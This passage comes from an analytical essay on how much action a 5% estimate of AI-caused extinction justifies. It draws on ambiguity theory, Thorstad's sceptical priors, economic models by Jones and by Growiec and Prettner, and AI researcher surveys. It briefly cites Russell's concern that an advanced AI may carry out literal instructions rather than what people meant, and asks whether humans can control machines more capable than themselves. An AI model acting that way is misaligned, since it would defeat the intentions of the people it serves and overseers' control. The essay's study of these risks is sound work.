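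Economists call uncertainty about a probability *ambiguity*, and the best-known theories of it recommend more caution. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for people who can only give a range of probabilities. Under this rule, they evaluate each option at the least favourable probability in the range and choose the one with the best result. Suppose the range is 1% to 16%, the disaster would cause a loss of 100 units, and a safety programme costing 1 unit would halve the risk. The worst expected loss is 16 units without the programme and 9 with it, including the programme's cost. The programme is therefore worth having, and uncertainty about the estimate strengthens the case for it, because the decision now depends on 16% rather than 5%.

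The same rule counts against programmes that may not work. If this one might halve the risk or might do nothing, its worst expected loss is 1 + 16 = 17, and a cautious person rejects it. Ambiguity about the remedy therefore weighs against the reason to act that ambiguity about the danger provides. People who object to soft probabilities are usually thinking only of ambiguity about the danger.

### Thorstad's case for a much lower figure

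David Thorstad, the philosopher whom Pierson and Gibert interview, rejects the first premise. He thinks a forecast combines a signal from the truth, random noise and the biases of the forecaster's community. On a question as hard as this one, he thinks the forecast is almost all noise, so people should stay close to what they believed before seeing it.

The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad starts from an estimate a couple of orders of magnitude lower, around 0.2%. He argues that many species last for millions of years and that humans are especially hard to kill because they are numerous, widespread and able to plan. He can name only one mammal species that a disease has wiped out, a rat confined to a single island.

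Thorstad also complains of what he calls "regression to the inscrutable". Asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war all looked like possible causes of extinction until people studied them and found that they probably weren't. People who believe extinction risk is high then put most of the probability on future technologies that nobody can study yet. He thinks they should have lowered their estimate for those technologies too.

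How far this should lower an estimate for AI depends on what the failed cases have in common with the case for AI. If people feared asteroids and AI for the same bad reason, such as a taste for stories about the end of the world, finding that asteroids are harmless should make them doubt their fear of AI too. But how often asteroids hit the Earth is not evidence about whether people can control machines more capable than themselves. The record of other species is also of limited use, since none of them built such machines, and humans' ability to plan helps them less against something that plans better. Thorstad concedes that his disagreement with the people he criticises is entirely about priors, and that at some point both sides run out of reasons to give.

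Thorstad directs his charge of bias at effective altruists, members of a charitable movement who, he says, talk one another into extreme views on internet forums. Most of the surveyed researchers don't belong to that movement, so the charge applies less well to them than his charge of noise does. Even so, someone who starts at Thorstad's 0.2% and gives the researchers' 5% a tenth of the weight in a linear pool ends at about 0.7%, or some 54 million expected deaths.

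He also argues that if extinction risk stays high, surviving this century secures much less of the distant future than people imagine. At a 20% risk every century, humanity's chance of lasting 27 centuries is about 0.2%. Anyone who counts on trillions of future lives has to assume that the risk will soon fall by several orders of magnitude and stay there. This is a serious problem for arguments like Greaves and MacAskill's, but it does not change the 400 million expected deaths among people now alive.

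### What the benefits could justify

The third premise does not account for people's willingness to accept large risks for large enough benefits. A patient may agree to an operation that kills one person in 20 if leaving the disease untreated would be worse. The surveyed researchers also expected large benefits from AI, and in 2023 they gave on average more than twice as much probability to an extremely good outcome as to an extremely bad one.

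Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how much risk such benefits could justify. In one of the paper's models, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but first brings a single, immediate chance of killing everyone. Building it is worthwhile if

(1 − risk) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI

so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI). The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption stops making people better off. At a value of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and at 3 it adds a quarter as much. The table gives the highest acceptable risk, first if AI only makes people richer and then if it also halves death rates, which would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

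| Risk aversion | AI only raises growth | AI also halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If AI only makes people richer, the highest extinction risk worth accepting at a risk aversion of 2 is 4.9%, almost exactly the researchers' median of 5%. Even infinite wealth would raise that limit only to 7.1%, because people who already have plenty gain little from having more. The limit is well above 5% if AI also makes people live much longer, since longer lives are the same kind of good that extinction would take away.

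In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far stricter conclusion. In their baseline, where AI raises growth to 30% a year and risk aversion is 1.5, a planner acting for humanity would build AI only if the immediate risk of extinction were below 0.28%. That limit rises to about 45% if risk aversion is 1 and falls to about 0.001% if it is 2.

Much of the gap between the two papers comes from how they value life. Jones sets the value of a year of life at six times a year's consumption, in line with the figures US agencies use. Growiec and Prettner don't set this value directly, but their baseline results imply that it is about 430 times a year's consumption. Using Jones's value in their model, with everything else unchanged, raises the limit from 0.28% to about 16%. Their baseline is therefore weak evidence that 5% is too much to accept.

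The gamble's potential gains and losses also fall on different people. Jones told SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, that entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Poor people, who have more to gain from growth, could also reasonably accept more risk than rich people.

Both papers compare building risky AI with not building it, and leave out the option of making it safer first. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. A patient who accepts a 5% chance of dying in an operation still wants the surgeon to reduce it. Large benefits can therefore outweigh the case for giving up on AI without weakening the case for serious concern.

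### Whether there is anything useful to do

Thorstad asks Pierson and Gibert to imagine a rich foundation during the Great Depression that locks its granary to save the food for future generations. When hungry people ask what it will do for those generations, it replies that there is probably something useful to do. He thinks diverting money from fighting malaria to preventing extinction is similar, since nobody has shown which measures would work. He also thinks lobbying about extinction provoked a backlash against all AI regulation, which left problems such as fraud and deepfake pornography unaddressed. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, agrees that a constant focus on the end of the world has made matters worse.

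A large danger justifies spending only if the spending reduces it, but the reduction can be very small. If preventing one death is worth $10 million, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million is worth $10 to each American, or about $3.4 billion nationally. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should support a programme costing that much if it would cut that risk by one part in 50,000, while someone who puts it at 0.1% would need a cut of one part in 1,000.

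The case for very large sums is harder to make. In the baseline of Jones's 2025 model, the risk of extinction over the next ten years is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The optimal spending in this baseline is 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. It falls to 8.3% if the ten-year risk is 0.5%, which is equivalent to 5% per century spread evenly, and to zero if the risk is 0.1%. When Jones varies the risk between 0 and 10% along with the other assumptions, optimal spending averages 20.7% of GDP, although it is still zero in about one simulation in eight.

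These amounts look too high by the paper's own figures. Jones values eliminating the removable part of the 1% risk at about 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% a year for ten years adds up to 158%. The March 2025 draft seems to compare the full value of the lives saved with only one year's spending. Correcting this has the same effect as dividing every risk by ten. The best level of spending is then zero for a 1% risk over the decade and 8.3% of GDP for a 5% risk.

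That zero comes from assuming that the first dollars spent achieve little more than later ones. But a neglected problem often has some cheap and effective remedies. With the assumption corrected, a 5% risk spread over a century supports paying for those remedies, but doesn't by itself support spending several percent of GDP.

### What the respondents themselves concluded

In the 2023 survey that produced the 5% median, Grace and colleagues also found that 70% of respondents wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more than it did, up from 49% in 2016. At least 30% thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about each of the 11 dangers listed, and 73% thought so about AI helping dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses.

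The researchers sounded less alarmed in their other answers. The survey asked them about a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI may carry out people's literal instructions instead of what they meant. Among the respondents, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. When asked to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely".

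These views are compatible with a 5% credence. A researcher can see a real danger and also think that most of the public fears the wrong thing, such as robots that turn evil. A problem can also be important but not yet ready to work on, particularly if the technology seems decades away. That expected delay is a weaker reason to wait now than in 2023, since AI has advanced faster than these researchers expected.

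Deferring to researchers on the probability of extinction doesn't require accepting their priorities. There is reason to defer to them on whether safety research is feasible, because they know what research in their field can achieve. But how much risk people should accept is a question of values, which technical expertise doesn't help to answer. Researchers' careers also depend on AI development continuing. Still, their answers show that most people who gave figures like these didn't treat them as a reason to set aside all other priorities.

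### Attention, research, regulation or a halt

People who argue about whether 5% is "serious" often have different responses in mind, and a costly response needs a higher credence than a cheap one. The break-even credence for a response is

cost / (share of the risk it removes × value of the lives at stake)

At $10 million per life, the 340 million lives in the United States are valued at $3,400 trillion. The table uses invented but fairly modest costs and effects for the first three responses. For a permanent halt, it uses the range of limits from Jones's 2023 model.

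| Response | Cost | Share of risk removed | Break-even credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, such as a public inquiry | $100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.03% |
| A research programme | $100 billion | 1 in 100 | 0.3% |
| Strict regulation | $3 trillion, or about 1% of GDP for ten years | 1 in 10 | 0.9% |
| A permanent halt | All the benefits of advanced AI | All | 1.9% to 57% |

A credence of 5% is well above the first three thresholds. Thorstad's 0.2% justifies only the inquiry. If each of the first three measures worked a tenth as well as assumed, its threshold would be ten times higher, and 5% would no longer justify the regulation. Someone who counts only literal extinction would need to compare the thresholds with their credence in literal extinction alone.

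For individuals, paying attention mostly takes time. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, published in October 2026, the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes agreeing to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He agreed because he didn't know how worried to be, not because he was an expert or greatly alarmed. He had worried more about climate change and had avoided the subject of AI, partly because he feared what believing in the danger would demand of him. The essay compares the debate to a stack of layers, with the objections that occur to everyone at the bottom, the standard replies above them, and replies to those replies higher up. Gowers's own objections had all come from the bottom layer, including that an AI would need to want things before it could want to kill people.

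Gowers is too uncertain to argue for any particular level of risk, and asks only that people who dismiss the danger check whether their reasons already have answers. That is a sensible first step for anyone who holds a 5% credence purely out of deference, since they know the researchers' conclusion but not the arguments. According to the essay, mathematicians would save over eight million expected lives if they could lower the risk by 0.1%. This is correct if 0.1% means a tenth of a percentage point, but removing a thousandth of a 5% risk would save about 400,000.

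Other mathematicians have gone further. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, reports that 42 mathematicians told the society's president in September that people should be very worried about the speed of AI development. Mathematicians have seen that speed for themselves and, as Green says, can judge it independently of the AI companies. It is less clear that they have special insight into whether fast progress will end in extinction.

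Slowing down is a milder response than a permanent halt, and the 2023 respondents were split on it. Grace and colleagues asked them which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current pace and 39% a faster one.

In Jones's model, advanced AI can cut the death rate from 1% a year to 0.5%, so delaying it by a year would lead to about 40 million more deaths worldwide. If every life counts equally, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least half a percentage point. That is a tenth of the risk for someone whose credence in extinction is 5%, and all of it for someone whose credence is 0.5%.
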